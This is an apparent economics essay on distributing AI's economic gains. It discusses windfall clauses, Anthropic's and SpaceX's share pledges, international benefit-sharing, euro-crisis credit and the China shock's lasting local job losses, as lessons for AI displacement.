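Companies that sign a clause pledging part of their profits might fall behind companies that don't. The clause shouldn't affect a signer's prices much, since the price that earns the most profit is the same whether the company keeps all of the profit or 80% of it. The harm would come from investors valuing its shares less. If nearly all of a company's value lay in the chance of earning $2 trillion a year, the clause would make its shares worth up to 8.5% less, and it would have to issue more of them to raise the same money or to pay staff in shares. A signer that falls behind for this reason may never owe anything, and a company that promised nothing would win instead. Companies could sign on condition that their main rivals do too, or governments could require the clause in return for contracts and permits.

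The definition of profit is another weak point. A company that spends everything it earns on new data centres can report little profit while its value rises sharply. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz. A clause that counted profit after such spending might pay nothing for many years. A promise of shares avoids this problem because shares gain value as soon as investors expect profits.

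Directors must also answer to shareholders, who could object that the company is giving away their money. American courts have allowed reasonable company donations since the 1950s. In 1969, a Delaware court used the limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide to what is reasonable, and that limit is now 10% of taxable income. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, a company would pay more than 10% of its profit once that profit passes about $2.3 trillion. They argue that courts should judge the decision as of the date the company signs, when the expected cost is small and the company gains goodwill from the public, regulators and its own staff. This defence is reasonable but untested, and it weakens as the expected cost rises.

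Some companies have more freedom to give money away. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated public benefit. This status makes giving easier but doesn't require any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for getting that balance wrong, so a Kenyan who hoped to benefit could not.

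A company's promise is binding only if someone outside the company can enforce it. A press release gives nobody that right, but a contract with an independent trust could let the trust sue. OpenAI came closest to having a windfall clause, but later dropped the arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That stake is worth a great deal today, while the old cap might have given the nonprofit nothing. But the cap would have paid the most in the extreme case that O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind, and the company negotiated it away less than seven years later, once that case looked less remote.

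### Two pledges from autumn 2026

In *Investing in the public benefit*, announced on 18 October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. The wording allows two readings. If each step is 50% above the last one, a tenfold rise in value contains five steps, and the fund could reach 15%. If the steps are always measured from the baseline, the same rise contains 18 steps, and the fund could reach 41%. The board can choose not to make the later grants, so Anthropic has committed only to the first 5%.

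Anthropic puts the total pledged at about 20% of its shares, including the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth and a programme that matches employees' donations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Most of that depends on what individuals choose to do with their own money.

For each $1 trillion that Anthropic is worth, the first 5% is worth $50 billion, or about $6 for each person in the world. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, it could spend $2 billion annually, a little over 1% of rich countries' aid in 2025. A sum that small would do the most good if the fund concentrated it on a few places or groups.

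Anthropic has suggested that its proposed public benefit fund could make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and gave workers hurt by AI as an example of what it might address. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), the recipients and the fund's governance were still undecided on 26 October. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, which lets Anthropic switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. American charities must use their money for charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can enforce that, but Anthropic's structure lacks this protection. A foreign government could therefore hardly plan its budget around the fund. The company does have some internal checks. An independent trust elects most of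 its directors, and after the listing the founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

The second pledge covers only children in the United States. In October Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, promised every American child a SpaceX share. The gift is worth about $10.8 billion, or 1% of his SpaceX holdings, according to *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026). On 25 November SpaceX pledged to give one newly issued share to every active Trump Account, a tax-favoured investment account that Congress created in 2025, and Musk will match it (SpaceX, 2026). The company's part still needs approvals.

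In *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, Lin (2026) calculated that two shares for each of nearly 70 million accounts were worth about $255 per child at that day's price, or nearly $18 billion in total. The gift could shrink to about $2.5 billion if accounts that parents have not yet claimed don't count. The government opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, and SpaceX hasn't said whether it will include the unclaimed ones. Families generally can't sell the shares for five years or until the end of the account's childhood period, whichever comes first, so the money won't help a parent who loses a job to AI next year.

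Children need only a Social Security number to qualify for an account, so some non-citizens can have one, but a child living in Kenya or Portugal gets nothing without that number. Divided equally among the world's approximately 2.4 billion children, $18 billion would be about $7.50 each. SpaceX's half of the gift dilutes existing shareholders by about 0.5%. If foreigners own a tenth of SpaceX, they will pay about $0.9 billion of that half.

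| Arrangement | Who decides | Who receives |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | Donor governments, every year | Poorer countries, and refugees in donor countries |
| Windfall clause | A company, in advance | Humanity in general |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board | Undecided |
| SpaceX gift | SpaceX and Musk | Children with Trump Accounts |

### Sharing access instead of money

Countries and companies could also share the technology itself. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish three things they could share:

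- **Resources** for building AI, such as computing power, data and trained people.
- **Access** to finished AI systems, through apps, paid connections for software developers or freely downloadable models.
- **Money**, such as cash, company shares or contributions to a global development fund.

Access costs the giver less than it is worth to the recipient, which is an advantage over giving money. In the earlier bookkeeping example, each region paid 12 for an AI service that cost its seller 3, and owning a hundredth of the seller raised residents' income from 88 to 97. Income would also reach 97 if the region owned no part of the seller but the seller charged only its costs, since companies would then save 17 on each 20 of wages instead of 8. The seller would give up 9 of profit per region but pay out no cash. The savings would go to the companies' owners, though, and the dismissed bookkeepers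 would benefit only if their own government taxed some of that money and passed it on.

Price is a barrier in poor countries. An AI subscription of $20 a month costs $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. People also need computers, electricity and reliable internet, and Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for basic digital infrastructure first because it is useful and carries little risk. The estimate by Cerutti and colleagues suggests that limits on access could lower output in emerging and low-income countries by 1%. A loss of that size in Africa would be about $30 billion a year, not much less than the direct aid the continent receives.

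Dennis and colleagues consider the possibility that such efforts are redundant, since software spreads easily and the leading chatbots were already available in most countries in January 2025. That is a good argument against subsidising chatbots for people who already use them, but a weaker one against subsidising tools that nobody would otherwise build because the customers are poor. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives two examples of what such tools can do. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its reports on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team turned paper clinic registers into digital dashboards and found that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. These are the company's own accounts of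 its product, and they cover time saved and problems found but not yet lives saved.

### Why states might share

Dennis and colleagues find three kinds of motive for sharing AI's benefits between countries. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster, and some want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves. Governments of leading AI countries may also want something in return, such as support for export controls, markets for their companies or a promise to follow safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compare this kind of exchange to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for limits on military use.

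The sums have been modest so far. In 2024 an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries, less than two cents per resident. China has made "shared benefits" a principle of its AI diplomacy and offers help with infrastructure. A country can use the competition between the two to get better terms, as the connector countries do in the studies of rival blocs.

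Sharing could also slow a dangerous race between countries, depending on what they share. Suppose a lagging country can join the race at a cost of 20, with a 30% chance of winning a prize of 100. It expects to gain 10, so it races. If the leader promises it 15 for staying out, accepting is the better choice. If the leader instead shares technology that raises the laggard's chance of winning to 50%, the expected gain from racing rises to 30, which makes a race more likely. The laggard also has to believe the promise of 15. If it thinks the leader is only 50% likely to pay, the promise is worth 7.5 to it, and it races anyway. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing technology carries the same danger.

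*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a three-part plan that combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries in the "Global Majority", mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, need to have in place before they can benefit.

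### Security and leverage

Sharing powerful AI could help people who want to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Sharing nuclear technology has carried a similar risk. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A downloadable AI model is harder to control than a reactor, because anyone who has it can copy it and the copies can't be recalled. Access through a company's servers is safer, since the company can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

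That same power to cut off a customer gives the company and its government leverage. A hospital system that runs on an American model needs the company and the American government to keep allowing access, and Dennis and colleagues worry that a country could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdrew the help. Help can end quickly, as it did with USAID. The American government froze most foreign aid in January 2025, within days of a change of president, and clinics that had relied on it for years had to close or send staff home.

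Security and independence therefore conflict, and the right balance depends on the use. A model that translates lessons or reads clinic registers poses little danger, so a country can reasonably insist on having its own copy, and can already download capable ones for free. Outsiders want to control the most advanced models because of their hacking and biological capabilities. For these models, access through servers is easier to justify, ideally under a contract with several suppliers so that no single government can switch everything off. Money creates no security risk of this kind, and the recipient can spend it on any supplier. Dennis and colleagues mention contracts that tie recipients to one company's cloud or forbid them to develop competing models. A country that accepted such terms would get cheap AI but weaken its future bargaining power.

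### What poorer countries ask for

African governments have mostly asked for the means to build their own AI industries. In April 2025, their declaration at a summit in Kigali called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawing on public, private and charitable money. The proposed sum is a third of one year's aid from all rich countries and 600 times the American-led partnership's pledge. The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, focuses on African skills and on African control of data and computing infrastructure.

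The aid cuts strengthened the case for self-reliance. In August 2025 Ghana's president, John Mahama, hosted a summit in Accra on "health sovereignty", where African leaders discussed funding more of their countries' health care themselves. The same preference for self-reliance explains why African states started the UN talks on tax, since a right to tax AI sellers would not depend on donors' decisions.

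The Pangoal researchers describe economies with weak AI industries as exporters of data and labour, and argue that these countries must help shape any rules for sharing AI rents across borders and paying for data. They say the main obstacle for the leading AI economies is unwillingness. This view is not neutral, because China is itself a leading AI economy and its government gains from presenting itself as the developing world's ally. But the claim about labour is easy to support. Workers in Kenya and the Philippines have labelled data and moderated content for American AI companies, often for a few dollars an hour, and received no shares in those companies.

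Dennis and colleagues recommend that poorer countries take part in decisions about AI governance generally, as well as in talks about sharing AI's benefits. Taking part does not by itself bring them money. In the UN tax talks, for example, developing countries can outvote the United States but cannot make it sign. They have more bargaining power where AI companies need something from them, such as electricity, minerals, data in local languages or permission to operate.

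## Borrowing, migration and losses that last

When foreign owners, taxes and aid cover only part of a loss, the people who suffer it can borrow, move away or consume less. In the euro area's debt crisis, whole countries could no longer borrow. When a surge in Chinese imports closed many American factories, the losses lasted and most people stayed where they were.

### How long a loan can help

Suppose a country's output falls by 5% for one year and the country can borrow at 4% interest. It borrows 4.8% of its usual output, so consumption falls by only 0.2%. From then on it pays 0.2% of output a year in interest and never repays the loan itself. If output instead stays 5% lower for good, consumption has to fall by the full 5%, because anything the country borrows now adds to its interest later. If the economy doesn't otherwise grow, the smallest cut in consumption that the country can keep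 up forever is

cut = loss × (1 − 1/(1 + interest rate)^years)

where "years" is how long the loss lasts.

| A 5% loss of output lasts | Cut in consumption at 4% interest | Cut at 9% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 30 years | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Forever | 5% | 5% |

Many poor countries pay close to the higher rate when they borrow in dollars, so borrowing helps them less with any temporary loss.

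A government rarely knows at the start how long a loss will last. Suppose output falls 5% below normal, and the government borrows to cover most of the loss because it believes every year that output will recover the next year. After ten years it owes 48% of output, and consumption is only 1.9% below normal. If it then accepts that the loss is permanent, consumption has to fall to 6.9% below normal, 5% for the lost output and 1.9% for interest. Lenders also have to guess how long the loss will last, and they may refuse to lend just when the borrower most needs the money.

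### How credit failed in the euro area

After the euro began in 1999, lenders no longer had to worry that Greece or Spain would devalue its currency, and money flowed from northern Europe into Ireland and the booming economies further south, mostly as debt. *Debt Crises and Risk-Sharing* (Kalemli-Ozcan, Luttini and Sørensen, 2013) compares countries' net foreign debt, which is what they owed foreigners minus what foreigners owed them, before and after the financial crisis. In Ireland, it rose from an average of 16% of output in 2000–2007 to 88% in 2010. Over the same period, it rose from 50% to 88% in Spain, from 62% to 107% in Portugal and from 65% to 96% in Greece.

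Kalemli-Ozcan and colleagues applied the usual risk-sharing regressions to 14 EU countries for 1990–2010, but split saving into government saving and private saving by households and companies. The table compares the five countries at the centre of the crisis (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain) with the other nine. Income from abroad, transfers and depreciation make up the rest of each total.

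| Share of a shock (%) | 1990–2007 | 2008–09 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five crisis countries: government saving | 15 | 73 | −38 |
| Five crisis countries: private saving | 16 | −25 | 57 |
| Five crisis countries: uncushioned | 61 | 51 | 114 |
| Other nine: government saving | 46 | 38 | 17 |
| Other nine: private saving | 14 | 19 | 44 |
| Other nine: uncushioned | 57 | 16 | 45 |

In 2008–09 the five governments ran large deficits that absorbed most of the shock, while frightened households and companies saved more. In 2010 lenders lost confidence in these governments, which had to cut their deficits while output was still falling. For every 1% that a crisis country's output fell behind the others, its consumption fell behind by 1.14%.

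Private debts became public debts. Ireland's net government debt averaged only 21% of output in 2000–2007, but reached 74% in 2010 after the government rescued the banks. Spain's was 49% in 2010, lower than Germany's. Even a government with moderate debts can lose its lenders, because it has to keep replacing old loans. If it owes 100% of output and a seventh of that falls due each year, it must borrow 14% of output every year to repay old loans, plus enough to cover any deficit. When lenders fear a default, they demand higher interest, which widens the deficit and makes a default more likely. Kalemli-Ozcan and colleagues point out that a fall in share prices hurts foreign shareholders but starts no such spiral.

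Very little of the cushion in the crisis countries came from abroad, even in 2008–09. Saving absorbed 47% of a shock in those years. Lower investment at home contributed 69%, and foreign lending, which shrank as output fell, contributed −22%. The five countries kept up their consumption by building fewer houses, roads and factories, and some of the forgone investment would have raised their output later.

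The estimate for 2010 covers five countries in one year. It also treats output as given, although budget cuts probably lowered output, so part of the 114% may reflect the harm done by the cuts. Such a collapse is unusual for rich countries. When a banking crisis hit Finland, Norway and Sweden in 1991–94, their governments' saving still absorbed 70% of a shock, compared with 76% in normal years. All three had their own currencies and let them fall in 1992, but the uncushioned share rose from 28% to 47%, perhaps because the countries had to pay high interest on their debts.

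### Rescue loans and the central bank

In May 2010 the other euro countries and the IMF agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. Euro governments also set up a temporary rescue fund, which lent to Ireland, Portugal and Greece. In 2012 they replaced it with a permanent one, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which can lend up to €500 billion. Spain borrowed about €41 billion from the ESM to repair its banks. These loans were cheaper than market borrowing and ran for decades, but they required further budget cuts. The rescue funds therefore kept governments from running out of money but did not restore the cushion that government deficits had provided in 2008–09.

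Greece also needed its creditors to bear part of the loss. In 2012 private bondholders gave up more than half of the face value of their bonds. Greek output still shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013 and had not recovered a decade later, so the loss lasted too long for any loan to make up for it.

One of the two ways the European Central Bank (ECB) supplied credit was almost automatic. When a Spanish company moved its deposits to a German bank, its Spanish bank could replace them by borrowing from the central bank, and Germany's Bundesbank received a claim on the ECB for the same amount. The Bundesbank's claims reached about €750 billion in August 2012, so public credit had replaced much of the private lending that had been withdrawn.

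The other was a promise by the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, who said in July 2012 that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ECB soon announced that it could buy the bonds of any government that was in a rescue programme. The interest rate on Spain's ten-year bonds fell from over 7% to about 5% by the end of the year. The ECB has never bought a bond under that scheme, so fear must have caused a good part of the crisis.

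It is unclear how far credit has recovered since then, because Gervais and Hosseini disagree with Kohler and colleagues about whether saving cushioned more or less after the crisis than before it. The evidence from the pandemic is clearer. Italy ran a deficit of more than 9% of output in 2020, yet that December it could still borrow for ten years at under 1%, because the ECB was buying government bonds on a huge scale and the EU had agreed to borrow jointly. However, lenders expected output to recover once the lockdowns ended. If AI displaced a country's main export, they would have less reason to expect a recovery. Countries outside the euro area also have no shared central bank to buy their bonds, so they would have to turn to the IMF, whose loans usually require budget cuts too.

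### American towns after the China shock

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that between 1990 and 2007 rising Chinese imports increased unemployment and lowered wages in the parts of the United States that made competing products. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed the same kinds of places up to 2019 and is the best measurement of a lasting local loss.

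It covers 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. The study calculates how exposed each zone was from the industries it had in 2000:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of that industry's US market)

If a fifth of a town's jobs are in furniture and Chinese imports grow by 15% of the American furniture market, the town's exposure is 3 percentage points. A city with 1% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 0.15 percentage points.

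American imports from China could also rise because Americans want more furniture, which would help furniture towns. The study therefore predicts each zone's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. A rise in those exports more likely reflects changes in China, such as cheaper production. Autor and colleagues then compare zones with the same overall share of factory jobs but different industries.

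The table compares a zone more exposed than three-quarters of the others with a zone more exposed than only a quarter of them.

| By 2019, compared with the less exposed zone | Difference |
|---|---|
| Factory jobs per 100 working-age residents | −1.2 |
| All jobs per 100 working-age residents | −1.1 |
| Income per person | −1.8% |
| Government transfers per person | +2.7% |
| Residents aged 25 to 39 | −3.9% |

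The growth in Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, but the loss of factory jobs deepened until 2015 and had barely eased by 2019. Other local employers did not take on the people who lost factory jobs. The income gap was 2.4% in 2015. The 2019 estimate is smaller and less certain, and the gap that year could have been zero.

The study's 1.8% figure for transfers comes from multiplying the wrong number in its own results. The correct figure is 2.7%, which adds only about 0.45% to income because transfers make up about a sixth of Americans' income. Without that addition, the income gap would have been about 2.2%, so transfers replaced around a fifth of the loss. Lower income tax replaced some more, which these figures don't show because they are before tax.

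Most of the extra transfers came through Social Security and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. People generally have to retire or prove that they are unable to work to claim them. The government thus replaced lost wages mainly by helping people leave work for good, and spending on programmes for poor families hardly rose. An early draft of Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 paper estimated that benefits rose by about a hundred times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

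These results compare places with each other, so they do not show that the United States lost overall. Standard trade models predict a small national gain from China's opening, and all Americans could buy cheaper goods. But those models predict income differences between regions only a quarter as large as those Autor and colleagues measured. Even after counting generous estimates of what consumers saved, many zones ended up poorer in absolute terms.

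### Who left and who stayed

After the China shock, only immigrants and American-born people aged 25 to 39 left exposed zones in significant numbers, although economists had long expected workers to move away from places that lose jobs. Bartik (2018) estimates that trade with China cut the earnings of existing workers in exposed zones by 4%, and that the fracking boom raised earnings by 7% in the zones that had it. Bartik's model can explain why workers did not move from the first zones to the second only if changing place, industry and occupation costs the equivalent of several years' income. These costs include leaving family and learning a new trade as well as moving expenses. Halving them would have reduced the local damage from Chinese imports by 35%.

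Falling house prices in the exposed zones also kept people in place, because they made staying cheaper for tenants and made it harder for owners to sell and buy elsewhere.

The effects varied greatly with residents' education. In zones with fewer graduates than the median, the working-age population did not shrink. Each extra point of exposure eliminated 1.7 factory jobs and 2.5 jobs in total per 100 working-age residents, so shops and services lost jobs as well. In zones with more graduates, each point of exposure cut the working-age population by about 9%, and the effect on income per person had faded to nearly zero by 2016. Part of that recovery may only reflect who left, because average income rises if lower earners leave.

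North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of American zones. In 2000, 43% of working-age residents in North Hickory had factory jobs and 16% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh-Cary. North Hickory's losses were deep and long-lasting.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using individual job records, found that places can recover without their workers recovering. By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs than they had lost, but the new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and immigrants in their first American jobs. The former factory workers mostly stayed, aged, and never fully made up their lost earnings. Fewer people moved into or out of the exposed zones than before, and the share of residents with a job remained low even though the number of jobs had recovered. The 2026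 version cites studies that found similar lasting losses among workers in Finland, Germany and Britain.

A regional average would miss the losses of displaced workers if newcomers earned as much as those workers lost. Income per person would look normal and a risk-sharing regression would show no shock, although the people who lost their jobs would be no better off.

### Migration and trade as cushions

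Migration between American states cushions shocks. If a state's output falls by 10% and nobody moves, output per resident also falls by 10%. If some people leave, fewer people share the remaining output, so output per resident falls by less. Kohler and colleagues measure this cushioning as the part of a change in total output that does not show up in output per resident.

| Share of a shock absorbed by migration | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
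|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 8% | 14% | 17% |
| Euro countries | 2% | 4% | 6% |

In the United States, the cushion from migration doubles with time while the cushion from saving almost disappears, so migration is one of the few buffers that helps more when a loss lasts. But even after five years, a 10% fall in output lowers output per resident by more than 8%. The European estimates for migration could all be zero. About 2.8% of the average US state's residents move to or from another state each year, compared with 0.16% in the euro area.

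The 17% estimate is probably too high for a place in decline today. It averages over shocks since 1963, and migration's share within a single year fell from 10% in the 1960s to 1% in 2008–2017. It also includes people who moved to booming states, and Kohler and colleagues cite research finding that departures from depressed states have declined most. Finally, the method counts migration as a cushion even when people leave for reasons unrelated to the local economy and their departure lowers output.

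Arora, Choo and Hu (2025), in *Spatial consumption risk sharing*, compare migration with trade and finance in a model of the 50 states. The median correlation between two states' consumption in the model is 0.42 before they shut off the channels one at a time.

| Channel closed | Correlation of consumption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.420 |
| Migration | 0.407 |
| Finance | 0.109 |
| Trade | 0.037 |

Trade matters most because a boom in one state makes its products cheaper for everyone else, as in Cole and Obstfeld's example. But the comparison exaggerates the difference between trade and migration. States trade a great deal and few people move in any year, so ending all trade is a much bigger change than ending all migration. In the model, poorer states would also have less stable consumption without finance or migration.

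These buffers work best between neighbours. In data for 1977–2019, Arora and colleagues find that doubling the distance between two US states raises the share of a relative output change that reaches consumption by about 10 percentage points, from a typical level of 50%. When oil production took off in North Dakota after 2006, nearby states sent it more goods and workers, and their own consumption rose more than that of distant states. This suggests that neighbours of an AI boom may share in its gains much more than countries on another continent.

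### AI and office cities

Job losses from AI could resemble those from the China shock. They may fall on places that specialise in one kind of work, while customers everywhere gain from cheaper services. The losses may also last, and the people who lose their jobs may not get the new ones.

But AI may hit different places. Chinese imports hurt small and medium-sized factory towns with few graduates, while much of the work that AI can do is office work, which is concentrated in large, rich cities more like Raleigh than North Hickory. Their residents have more savings, their employers are more varied, and places like these were the ones that adjusted after the China shock.

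They adjusted partly because people left for places that were still hiring. Suppose a country has ten equal cities and one of them loses 10% of its jobs. If enough people move to spread the loss evenly, each city ends up with 1% fewer jobs per resident. If all ten cities lose 10%, moving doesn't help. A paralegal who loses a job in Chicago because of AI may find that law firms in Dallas have stopped hiring too. Highly paid workers have also often taken out large mortgages expecting their salaries to continue, much as Spain borrowed during its boom before 2008. A permanent pay cut would leave them with the same debt and a smaller income.

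Smaller towns that depend on call centres, billing or claims processing are more like North Hickory. Their workers have fewer qualifications, and a single employer may provide much of the work. The China shock stopped growing after just under two decades, when much of China's workforce had already moved to cities and private companies. AI has no obvious end point, so a town may have to adjust while its losses are still growing.

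Moving is much harder between countries, because visa rules keep out most people who would gain from it. Migrants who do get in send money home, about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024 by the World Bank's estimate, which is nearly four times what rich countries gave in aid in 2025. This money protects a family whose village loses its call centre, as long as the relative abroad keeps a job. But emigration also leaves fewer people to repay the government's debt. If a country owes $10,000 per resident and a tenth of its people leave, the debt rises to about $11,100 for each person who stays. The young workers most likely to leave would also have paid the most tax.

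Hanson suggested in an interview with Brookings that governments give more help to places hit by such shocks, for example through higher unemployment benefits, larger tax credits for low-paid workers, and training suited to the region. Benefits and tax credits reach the people who lost their jobs, but money that attracts new employers may not, because most of the new jobs in the exposed American zones went to newcomers. The case for paying people directly is even stronger if AI eliminates office jobs in many cities at once.
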